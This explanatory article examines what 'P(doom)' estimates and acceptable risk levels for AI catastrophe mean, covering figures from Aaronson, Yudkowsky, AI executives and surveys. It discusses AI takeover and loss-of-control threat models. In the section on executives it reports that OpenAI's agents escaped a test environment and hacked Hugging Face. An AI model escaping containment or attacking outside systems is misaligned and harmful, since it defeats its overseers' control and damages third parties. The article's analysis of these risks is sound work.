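# How much risk of AI catastrophe AI leaders and the public say they would accept

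## What does it mean to call a chance of catastrophe acceptable?

Many people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss might happen if AI systems permanently took control from people. Researchers, executives and campaigners often say how likely they think an existential catastrophe is, but far fewer say how likely it would have to be before they wanted AI development to stop. The two answers are easy to confuse.

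### How P(doom) came into use

People commonly call this estimate P(doom), where P stands for probability. The term began as shorthand, and partly as a dark joke, among rationalists, a loose network of people who write online about reasoning and AI risk. The programmer Tim Tyler probably used it first, in a 2009 comment on the rationalist forum LessWrong. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of AI's dangers.

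Such figures now reach a large audience. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making AI systems behave as intended, reposted it and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

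Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the term "p(doom)", meaning the probability of an AI catastrophe. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks doom is very likely, compared the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. His more substantial complaints are that people with the same number can have wildly different pictures of what will happen, and that a useful probability has to be conditional on what people do. Other writers on the same forum defend the numbers, arguing that words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people.

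### Estimates, stated levels and implied levels

P(doom) is an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. An acceptable risk level is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person or a rule would still allow AI development to go ahead, and it depends on how much that person thinks AI is worth. Neither number determines the other, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent may find it intolerable, while someone who puts it at 20 percent may want to proceed. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how readers mistook the 2 percent risk he might accept for an estimate of the actual risk.

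Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe may still be willing to see AI developed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a large survey of AI researchers, found that 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, from AI that matches human abilities. But 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38 percent chose faster than the current speed and 35 percent chose slower. None of these questions measured what risk respondents would accept, so the answers don't establish an acceptable level.

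Acceptance is stated when someone names a level of risk they would accept, and implied when an observer infers that level from their conduct. If an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and keeps building, an observer may conclude that the engineer accepts a risk of at least 10 percent. Much of the anger at AI companies rests on this reasoning, which has some force because conduct can show priorities that people would rather not state. But the inference may be wrong. The engineer may believe that the work lowers the risk, or that stopping would change nothing because somebody else would take over. Aaronson's job at OpenAI, for example, did not show that he consented to the risk. He was working at the time on watermarking and other ways to make the company's products safer, and friends who were far more frightened of AI than he was urged him to continue.

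### Why bare percentages cannot be compared

The chance of catastrophe someone gives depends on which outcome they are estimating. The 50 percent chance in the headline of TechRadar's 2023 article *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* came from a podcast interview with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In the same interview, Christiano gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. To clear up the confusion, he then published separate guesses: 22 percent for an AI takeover, 20 percent for the death of most humans within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46 percent for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future by then. "Christiano's P(doom)" could therefore mean any of these figures, and he added that his numbers vary from day to day.

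The ambiguity can also hide a disagreement about which risks are acceptable. In a comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), a reader imagines a man named Bob who gives a P(doom) of 5 percent and says that building AI is worth the risk. By doom, Bob means that AI kills everyone. He also thinks it 95 percent likely that humans lose power to AI for good, and he accepts that too. A listener who counts permanent loss of power as doom will think Bob accepts a 5 percent chance of it, when he actually accepts a 95 percent chance.

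Small changes in wording affect even specialists' answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of one question. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent when the question asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent when it asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its figures should have been lower, not higher. The choice between median and mean also matters, because a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. A writer could honestly report the answers to the first version as either "5 percent" or "16 percent".

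Percentages also differ in the conditions attached to them. Christiano guessed that the chance of AI systems built by humans taking over was 15 percent overall, but about 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience the researchers' question, but told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the researchers' 5 percent. Most of that gap probably reflects who chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Kestin and Soares note that the added condition may also have raised the answers.

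Other estimates assume that a particular technology arrives. King's list of meanings for P(doom) includes the chance that humans die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what human minds do) and the chance that they die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 50 percent chance of being fatal if it does, can truthfully answer 50 percent if the question assumes it arrives, or 25 percent if it doesn't.

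Deciding whether to go ahead with AI development requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it goes ahead. An all-things-considered P(doom) also takes into account the chance that governments step in. A person may therefore give a low figure because they expect governments to stop AI development, and it would be a mistake to use that figure as a reason for not stopping it.

### Converting between periods

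The same danger can look large or small depending on the period an estimate covers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But in September 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance "that things go really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction and has no date. The paper contrasts his estimate with those of experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The experts are plainly less worried than Amodei, but we can't tell by how much unless the estimates cover the same outcome and period.

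Arithmetic can settle the period, at least roughly. If the chance of catastrophe in one period is *p*, the chance of getting through that period is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* such periods in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

One proposal for AI rules would cap the risk at 1 percent a month, which comes to 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 percent, a year. For very small risks, multiplying the annual risk by the number of years is accurate enough, so 1 in 100 million a year is about 1 in a million over a century. The table applies the formula to these risks and to the estimates above. It takes "a few decades" as thirty years and counts the experts' 2 percent from 2026.

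| Figure | Per year | Over ten years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a month | 11 percent | 70 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 10 percent in ten years | 1.05 percent | 10 percent | 65 percent |
| 25 percent in thirty years | 0.95 percent | 9 percent | 62 percent |
| 2 percent in 24 years | 0.08 percent | 0.8 percent | 8 percent |
| 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

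On these assumptions, a 10 percent risk over one decade and a 25 percent risk over three decades are almost the same yearly risk. The experts' figure is less than a tenth of either.

The conversion assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that if catastrophe has not yet happened, its chance of happening in the next year is always the same. This assumption fits a background danger such as nuclear war better than it fits AI. Many people expect the danger from AI to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, and a 10 percent risk from a single launch stays 10 percent however many years pass, so it has no yearly equivalent. If there are many launches, *n* should count launches rather than years. Ten launches at 1 percent each carry a total risk of about 9.6 percent.

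### Risk compared with what?

A percentage also needs a baseline. An absolute baseline is a world in which nobody builds advanced AI, so the risk is the whole chance that AI causes a catastrophe. A counterfactual baseline is the world as it would be if one company or country stopped while the others continued, so the risk is only what that company or country adds. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent when a certain company builds advanced AI and 19 percent when it stops, the company takes part in a 20 percent risk and adds one percentage point. Its critics will cite the larger number and its staff the smaller one, and both are correct. But the smaller number depends on a guess about what rivals would do, and the company has an interest in guessing that they would do the same or worse.

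Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. His team proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan. He backs the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse, and he believes humans would more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continued. It would be badly misleading to list him as someone who finds a 15 percent risk of catastrophe acceptable, because he accepts it only to avoid a risk he thinks is greater.

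Forgoing AI would not remove all risk. Nuclear war or an engineered disease could still ruin humanity's prospects, and people would go on dying of ordinary causes. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since anyone who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

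A patient is deciding whether to have a risky operation. The baseline is life without surgery, in which the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. If the operation succeeds, the patient can expect many more years in better health. If it fails, the patient dies on the operating table, which is the catastrophe. The break-even risk is the chance of failure at which operating and not operating have the same expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. It depends on how much better success is than the baseline and how much worse the catastrophe is. A patient with a week to live has little to lose and should accept very bad odds that a patient with a mild complaint should refuse.

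Two people who agree on P(doom) can still disagree about going ahead if one expects AI to cure ageing and the other expects it only to improve office software. A risk below break-even also does not by itself justify going ahead, because the calculation compares operating now with never operating. A patient might instead wait for a more skilful surgeon, and AI developers might wait for better safety methods. The comparison with surgery also understates the problem of consent, since a patient accepts the risk only for themselves, while whoever launches a superintelligence accepts it for everyone.

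### Whose losses count

How bad a catastrophe would be depends on an old dispute in ethics. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway count. Extinction would then be very bad because it would mean eight billion early deaths, but all those people would die eventually, and a technology that might greatly extend their lives could be worth a large risk to them. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, so the loss would also include every generation that might have followed. Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, because so much is at stake, even a tiny reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe could plausibly have very high expected value. The break-even risk is usually much lower on this view, though it need not be zero, since humanity might also die out without AI.

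The views differ just as much over delay. Bostrom says 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. For someone who counts only existing people, each year of waiting has to improve safety enough to make up for those deaths. For someone who also counts future generations, even a very long wait can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that high risks are often worth taking, but only from the person-affecting view. Bostrom had planned to cover the impersonal view as well, and an online note to the paper says that choosing the best timeline, all things considered, would mean weighing other important factors that the paper leaves out.

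## Which researchers have named a level they would accept?

Very few researchers have publicly named the chance of catastrophe they would accept. The clearest examples are Scott Aaronson, who said up to 2 percent in 2023, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said just under 50 percent in 2022. They had different catastrophes and rewards in mind, and they made very different assumptions about what would happen if nobody took the risk.

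### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In his February 2023 post *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, wrote that the risk of existential catastrophe he would accept "might be as high as 0.02", in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as those questions have answers. He called the highest probability a person would accept on these terms their "Faust parameter". The post explained why he disagreed with people who had written to him to say that OpenAI was risking humanity's future.

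The figure is the risk he would accept in a single bargain, with no time limit, and his main reason for accepting it was curiosity. He imagined a future model explaining consciousness, finding the true quantum theory of gravity or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He wouldn't want the answers if humanity were certain to die out straight afterwards, but he would accept a small chance of that happening.

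A 2 percent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. The bargain also assumes that humanity must take the whole risk to get any of the answers, but weaker AI systems or human scientists might provide some of them.

Most of the post defends letting the chatbots of 2023 exist, which is a more modest position than accepting a 2 percent chance of extinction. Aaronson pointed out that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He worried that if researchers called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before the real dangers arrived. He also thought that caution could backfire. He argued that the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but worsened climate change by increasing dependence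 on fossil fuels. These arguments don't show that knowledge is worth a 2 percent chance of extinction, and Aaronson did not claim that they do.

An early commenter called Aaronson's position inconsistent. The commenter thought nobody could reasonably put the chance of AI doom below 30 percent, far above Aaronson's limit of 2 percent, so Aaronson ought to want AI stopped. But his position is inconsistent only if he shares the commenter's estimate, and he had not yet given his own.

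Other readers mistook the 2 percent risk Aaronson would accept for his P(doom), his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why it was so low, Aaronson replied that the answer depends heavily on the question. Even before the recent progress in AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2 percent, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He also expected AI to be involved in any such catastrophe, because it would be involved in everything. But he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2 percent too.

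Aaronson's estimate and his limit are the same number, but the limit covers any existential catastrophe, while the estimate covers only extinction in which the AI race is a central cause. If he had estimated the chance that AI causes any existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of human control, his answer might have exceeded his limit.

Aaronson concluded that research should proceed "with extreme caution", but this conclusion did not depend on his Faust parameter. He also gave a similar or perhaps higher chance that the AI race would play a central role in saving humanity. If AI is at least as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, building it does not raise the overall chance of extinction, so even someone who would risk nothing for the sake of curiosity could agree to it. This argument depends on the chance of rescue being that high, and Aaronson offered no evidence for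 that beyond his own judgement.

He does not treat such numbers as precise. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) that April, he said that after 25 years in quantum computing theory he could not predict the field's discoveries even a few years ahead, so he was even less able to predict AI's effects over a century. His "might be as high as" is best read as a rough upper limit on the risk he would accept.

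### Yudkowsky's fifty percent

Yudkowsky gave his figure in a long list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that he would accept a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people if somebody could get a powerful AGI to carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task".

He said this in answer to critics who thought he would accept nothing short of proven safety. He told them he was not asking for certainty that an AI would spare everyone, and that he would count the problem as solved if anyone survived. Smaller chances of killing fewer people would be "a nice luxury". He also thought that anyone who could reduce the risk of extinction from near certainty could probably get it below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. He would therefore have accepted a risk above fifty percent, and fifty percent was not his target.

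The outcome he named is not the same as an existential catastrophe. It includes an AI killing two billion people, even if humanity later recovered. Extinction would also kill more than a billion people, so his test requires the chance of extinction to be under 50 percent, but it sets no limit on the chance that everyone lives and AI permanently holds power.

He would have taken such odds because he thought the alternative was almost certain death. He argued that computer chips were everywhere and knowledge of how to use them was spreading, so about two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. An agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only delay this, and building a weak, safe system would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He concluded that somebody had to build an AGI strong enough to prevent all the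 others, which is what he meant by a pivotal task. His usual example was destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs, though he said he did not advocate this.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AGI that passed his test. A task big enough to stop every other developer would need a powerful system, and he thought no system that powerful would be safe by default.

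The argument is weakest where it dismisses a halt. Yudkowsky claimed that holding back only buys time unless all progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. If governments could enforce that, or even something close to it, declining to build AGI would no longer mean near-certain death, and there would be little reason to accept a 50 percent chance of a billion deaths.

### How the alternative changes the answer

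A simple model can put the two figures on the same scale. Give an existential catastrophe a value of 0 and survival without advanced AI a value of 1. Let survival with AI be worth 1 + *g*, where *g* is the extra benefit it brings, and let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if one declines to build it. Building AI at a risk of *p* is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1 − *a*, so the break-even risk is

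1 − (1 − *a*)/(1 + *g*).

Aaronson mentions no danger from declining in his definition, so *a* is 0. A break-even risk of 2 percent then makes *g* about 0.02, so learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions would make the future about 2 percent better. Someone else could value the answers as much as Aaronson does but believe, like Yudkowsky, that catastrophe is nearly certain anyway. If *a* is 95 percent for that person, the break-even risk rises to about 95 percent.

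This leaves out the difference between a billion deaths and extinction. Even so, the two men could care equally about humanity's survival and about knowledge and still name figures as far apart as 2 and 50 percent. Their figures differ mostly because they disagree about what happens if a developer holds back.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors, when a rival faces the same choice. In the model above, a developer who expects a rival to start regardless will set *a* high, and so will the rival. Each may then accept a risk it would have refused if it were alone. Conitzer also argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about how self-improvement is likely to turn out. If so, *a* and *p* are both guesses, and nobody can calculate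 a break-even risk with much confidence.

### People who never agreed

Unlike Faust, who wagers his own soul, someone with a Faust parameter of 2 percent is wagering everyone else's life as well as their own. Aaronson wanted all of humanity to learn the answers, so the reward would be shared too. But people value those answers very differently, and a person with no interest in quantum gravity would face the same risk for much less benefit.

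Asked who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models on an unsuspecting world, Aaronson asked in return who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars or the internet, with all the upheaval they caused. He also asked by what right anyone would take generative AI away now that people have seen what it can do. This is a reasonable reply to someone who objects to upheaval, since societies have rarely voted on new technologies, but a poor one to someone who objects to risking extinction. Printers did not think their presses had a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and people who dislike an invention can usually campaign to restrict it later, which they could not do after extinction.

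On Yudkowsky's assumptions, no option respects everyone's consent, because other developers will expose the whole world to AGI whatever the first one does. But a small group would also be imposing the pivotal task on everyone else without asking. If the group were wrong about the danger, it would have risked a billion lives to prevent a disaster that would not have happened.

The same complaint lies behind Jacob Coxon's accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported his warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. A person can hold this view without having a specific limit in mind. They might tolerate a 1 percent risk if voters had approved it, but not if a company had imposed it.

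### Researchers who say the risk is too high

Researchers more often give an estimate and make clear that they find it alarming. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His own limit is presumably below 10 percent, but it could be 5 percent or one in a million. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. This is the same number Yudkowsky said he would settle for, but Irving was giving the risk he expects.

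Unlike Aaronson's, some of the best-known limits are not the risk a researcher would personally accept. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a far stricter limit than Aaronson's as a requirement for AI developers. Bostrom's much-quoted 97 percent is a break-even risk that he calculated from assumptions about how long people might live.

Large groups of researchers have also called for caution without naming a limit. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development deliberately. They did not say how high the risk would have to be before anyone used those tools. That may have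 made the statement easier to sign, since people who would accept very different levels of risk can agree that such tools would be useful.

### What surveys of researchers asked

Surveys could show whether these individuals are typical, but pollsters have mostly asked researchers how fast AI development should go. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems. He took this as a sign that unease had spread well beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

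The result can't show how much risk researchers would accept, because whether they want to slow down also depends on how high they think the risk is. The headline figure also combines researchers who want to stop, presumably because they think the present risk is too high, with those who want to slow down, who may be willing to go ahead with more time for safety work.

Earlier surveys found less support for slowing down. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what speed would make them most optimistic, slightly more chose a faster pace than a slower one. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a later survey of 4,260 AI researchers, run from University College London, in which about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent agreed. The questions in these surveys differed too much to measure any shift towards caution, though some shift would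 be unsurprising given how fast AI has advanced. For example, a researcher who is happy with the current pace could reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting anyone to slow down.

Most of the researchers who opposed maximum speed in the University College London survey must have had a main concern other than existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the survey and found that only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, whereas far more than 3 percent opposed maximum speed. Many more respondents may worry about existential risk to some degree.

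### A survey that did ask for a limit

One recent survey asked national security specialists, most of whom are not AI researchers, how much risk of AI catastrophe they would accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers collected between April and July 2026 from 111 people, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government. Respondents also estimated the actual risk, and among those who answered both questions, 61 percent put it at or above their own limit.

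This is stronger evidence than a general expression of worry, because it compares each person's estimate with that same person's limit. The limit was the highest risk at which respondents would still push to maintain US leadership in AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Someone whose estimate exceeds that limit may want the United States to slow down or make a deal with China, without necessarily wanting all AI development to stop. Someone who fears Chinese leadership in AI may have set a high limit for that reason alone.

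The published results suggest roughly how high the limits were. Only one respondent in four gave a 10 percent or greater chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050. If the researchers compared this estimate with each person's limit, at most 25 of the 61 percentage points can come from people who put the risk that high. At least 36 points must then come from people who put the risk below 10 percent and still found it at or above their limit, so more than a third of those who answered would have a limit under 10 percent.

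These respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of them put it at 10 percent or more. Most evidently think that people could lose control of an AI without a global catastrophe following, so we can't treat their limits for catastrophe as limits for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found the respondents deeply split over how much risk is acceptable, and suggested that it may be more urgent to agree on which actions to forbid regardless of the odds.

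## Why do executives who give high odds of catastrophe keep building?

Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman run some of the companies that build the most advanced AI, and all four have said publicly that AI could end in disaster. None of them appears to have said how high the risk would have to be for them to stop. Several of the reasons they have given for continuing would justify building AI at almost any level of risk.

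### What the executives estimated

News articles often list the executives' estimates side by side. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, a late-2025 interview with Stuart Russell, gives 25 percent for Amodei, 20 percent for Musk and 10 percent for Pichai. The figure for Pichai is a mistake, and the other two are vaguer than they look.

The 10 percent is podcast host Lex Fridman's own P(doom), which he gave when he asked Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, for his (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). Pichai did not give a number. He called the underlying risk "pretty high" but said he was optimistic because he expected people to unite against the danger if it became serious.

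Amodei's figure has risen, but he has been imprecise about what it measures. In 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that AI would go wrong. By June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) was giving his range as 10 to 25 percent. On stage that September, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term P(doom) and gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of them going "really, really well". Because these add up to 100 percent, the 25 percent, taken literally, covers every outcome that isn't very good, and his estimate for extinction alone would be lower. The rise since 2023 may therefore reflect a change of wording as much as growing worry.

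Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity "as high as 20%", in Axios's words. That outcome is clearer than the one in Amodei's estimate, but "as high as" suggests the top of a range, so 20 percent may not be Musk's best guess. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) still quoted about 20 percent for Musk and 10 to 25 percent for Amodei, although both figures were at least a year old by then.

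Altman, the head of OpenAI, is best known for describing the risk without a percentage. He said that if AI goes badly, it is "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*). Other founders are much less worried. Yann LeCun, who started AMI Labs, says that any figure is a wild guess and that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust, so his decision to build AI is consistent with his view of the risk.

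### What they say would make them stop

Altman could have named a limit in March 2023, when he spoke to ABC News about the release of GPT-4. The written account, Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), includes no level of risk at which he would stop building. At the time he did not share the fear of AI models that make their own plans. He called ChatGPT a tool "very much in human control" and worried more about which humans would control such tools.

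Altman sounded different by September 2026, when he told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI had paused some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt that its models' capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

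This condition compares how fast safety methods and capabilities advance, but it doesn't limit the risk. If both advanced at the same rate, OpenAI could meet the condition while the chance of catastrophe stayed at 20 percent. The condition also leaves OpenAI to judge whether safety work is keeping up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) came closer to saying when he would stop altogether. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is an extremely weak restriction, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, or even 90 percent, still believes that a safe outcome is possible. Amodei probably has a stricter test in mind, but he did not say what probability of catastrophe would make him stop.

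In June 2026, Amodei also proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should be able to block any advanced model that presents "unacceptable risks" in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He did not say how likely a disaster would have to be before the risk became unacceptable.

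### "Others will build it anyway"

Many executives argue that if their company stopped, a rival would take its place. Altman told ABC that OpenAI would not be the only creator of this technology and that others would drop some of OpenAI's safety limits. Anthropic also warns, in a passage of its revised safety policy quoted by Futurism, that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards.

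On this argument, a company should be judged by comparing the risk with it in the race to the risk without it. If the chance of catastrophe were 25 percent with Anthropic in the race and 30 percent without it, Amodei could find even a 1 percent risk intolerable and still be right to continue. Similarly, Daniel Kokotajlo backs his own plan because he thinks every alternative is more dangerous.

An AI company's rivals may be racing partly because it is. Amodei concedes that when Anthropic is ahead, it speeds up the whole field. A company that treats its competitors' speed as fixed will therefore overestimate how dangerous the world would be without it.

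The argument also supports a joint halt, because companies that continue only because the others will should welcome an agreement that binds everyone. Russell told Whitworth that the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, had described to him an arms race that no company could leave and only governments could stop. The executive expected governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell's account is second-hand, but it suggests that at least one executive would prefer strict regulation to the current race.

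Altman and Amodei signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But neither they nor Musk signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until it can be built safely. Russell, who signed the letter, blames investors, who he says will not tolerate anyone with second thoughts. Another possible reason, in Amodei's case, is that he thinks stopping AI development is both infeasible and undesirable.

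One of Amodei's reasons for continuing to build is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who considers a permanent AI-backed dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction might accept a considerable risk of extinction to avoid it. But this argument justifies moving only fast enough to stay ahead. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which leaves some time for safety work. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with him that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports.

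### "A careful company can lower the risk"

Amodei says he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could reduce the total risk from AI, including the risk from its rivals. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that a safe practice is possible and competition pushes other companies to copy it.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Later that month, the White House and AI companies agreed on voluntary commitments that recommended similar steps. This is consistent with his theory,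 though other companies might have accepted evaluators anyway after the Hugging Face attack.

Mowshowitz objects that a company that leads the race to the top also leads the race to superintelligence, and that its rivals follow it in both. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the trade-off is bad even if every company copies them. He also points out that others can imitate a company that isn't in first place. Amodei agrees, but says the effect is weaker when the company is behind.

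Anthropic reduces the overall risk only if its better practices lower it by more than the company's speed raises it. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei believes the company's record vindicates the strategy, but he is judging his own work. A timeline in The Next Web gives reasons for doubt. Within six months in early 2026, Anthropic published a long warning about AI's dangers, weakened its safety pledge, held back its most powerful model, called for an industry-wide slowdown and then released the model after all.

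Anthropic's commercial success makes its strategy harder to judge. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, notes that the steps Anthropic takes against catastrophe also make its models more reliable, which businesses want. He thinks Amodei's warnings are sincere but also serve as marketing. If customers will pay for safety, Amodei is right that market pressure can spread it. But a profitable safety measure is weak evidence of how much money Anthropic would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Quartz reports that Amodei himself has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

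### "The benefits are too great to give up"

Amodei has personal reasons for wanting AI soon. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If AI does bring such cures, people who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay.

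This is a strong argument for building advanced AI eventually, but a much weaker one against building it more slowly. A delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe enough, just as the patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

Amodei now accepts a version of this reasoning. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He still thinks the pause some researchers called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he also says a slowdown now would give the public more time to decide how to use AI, and a pause in 2023 would have done the same.

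Russell questions whether the benefits require the present risks. He thinks people can build a safe superintelligence, but by a long and difficult route that the companies are not following. If he is right, an executive who weighs vast benefits against a 25 percent risk has left out an option that might bring most of the benefits at a lower risk.

### "The odds are not fixed"

Amodei says the chance of disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He rejects the question of whether AI's benefits are worth its risks because, he says, people who ask it imagine a fixed chance of disaster, a roll of "grim cosmic dice". A developer can test a model carefully, look inside it to see what it is doing and hold it back if something seems wrong. He believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

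He is right that the chance isn't fixed, and this is a good reason to spend money on safety. But whether to go ahead depends on the choices people are likely to make, not just the best ones available to them. When Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of things going really badly, he presumably took into account his own company's efforts and everyone else's. Better choices could lower that figure, but this doesn't show that 25 percent is acceptable if nobody makes them.

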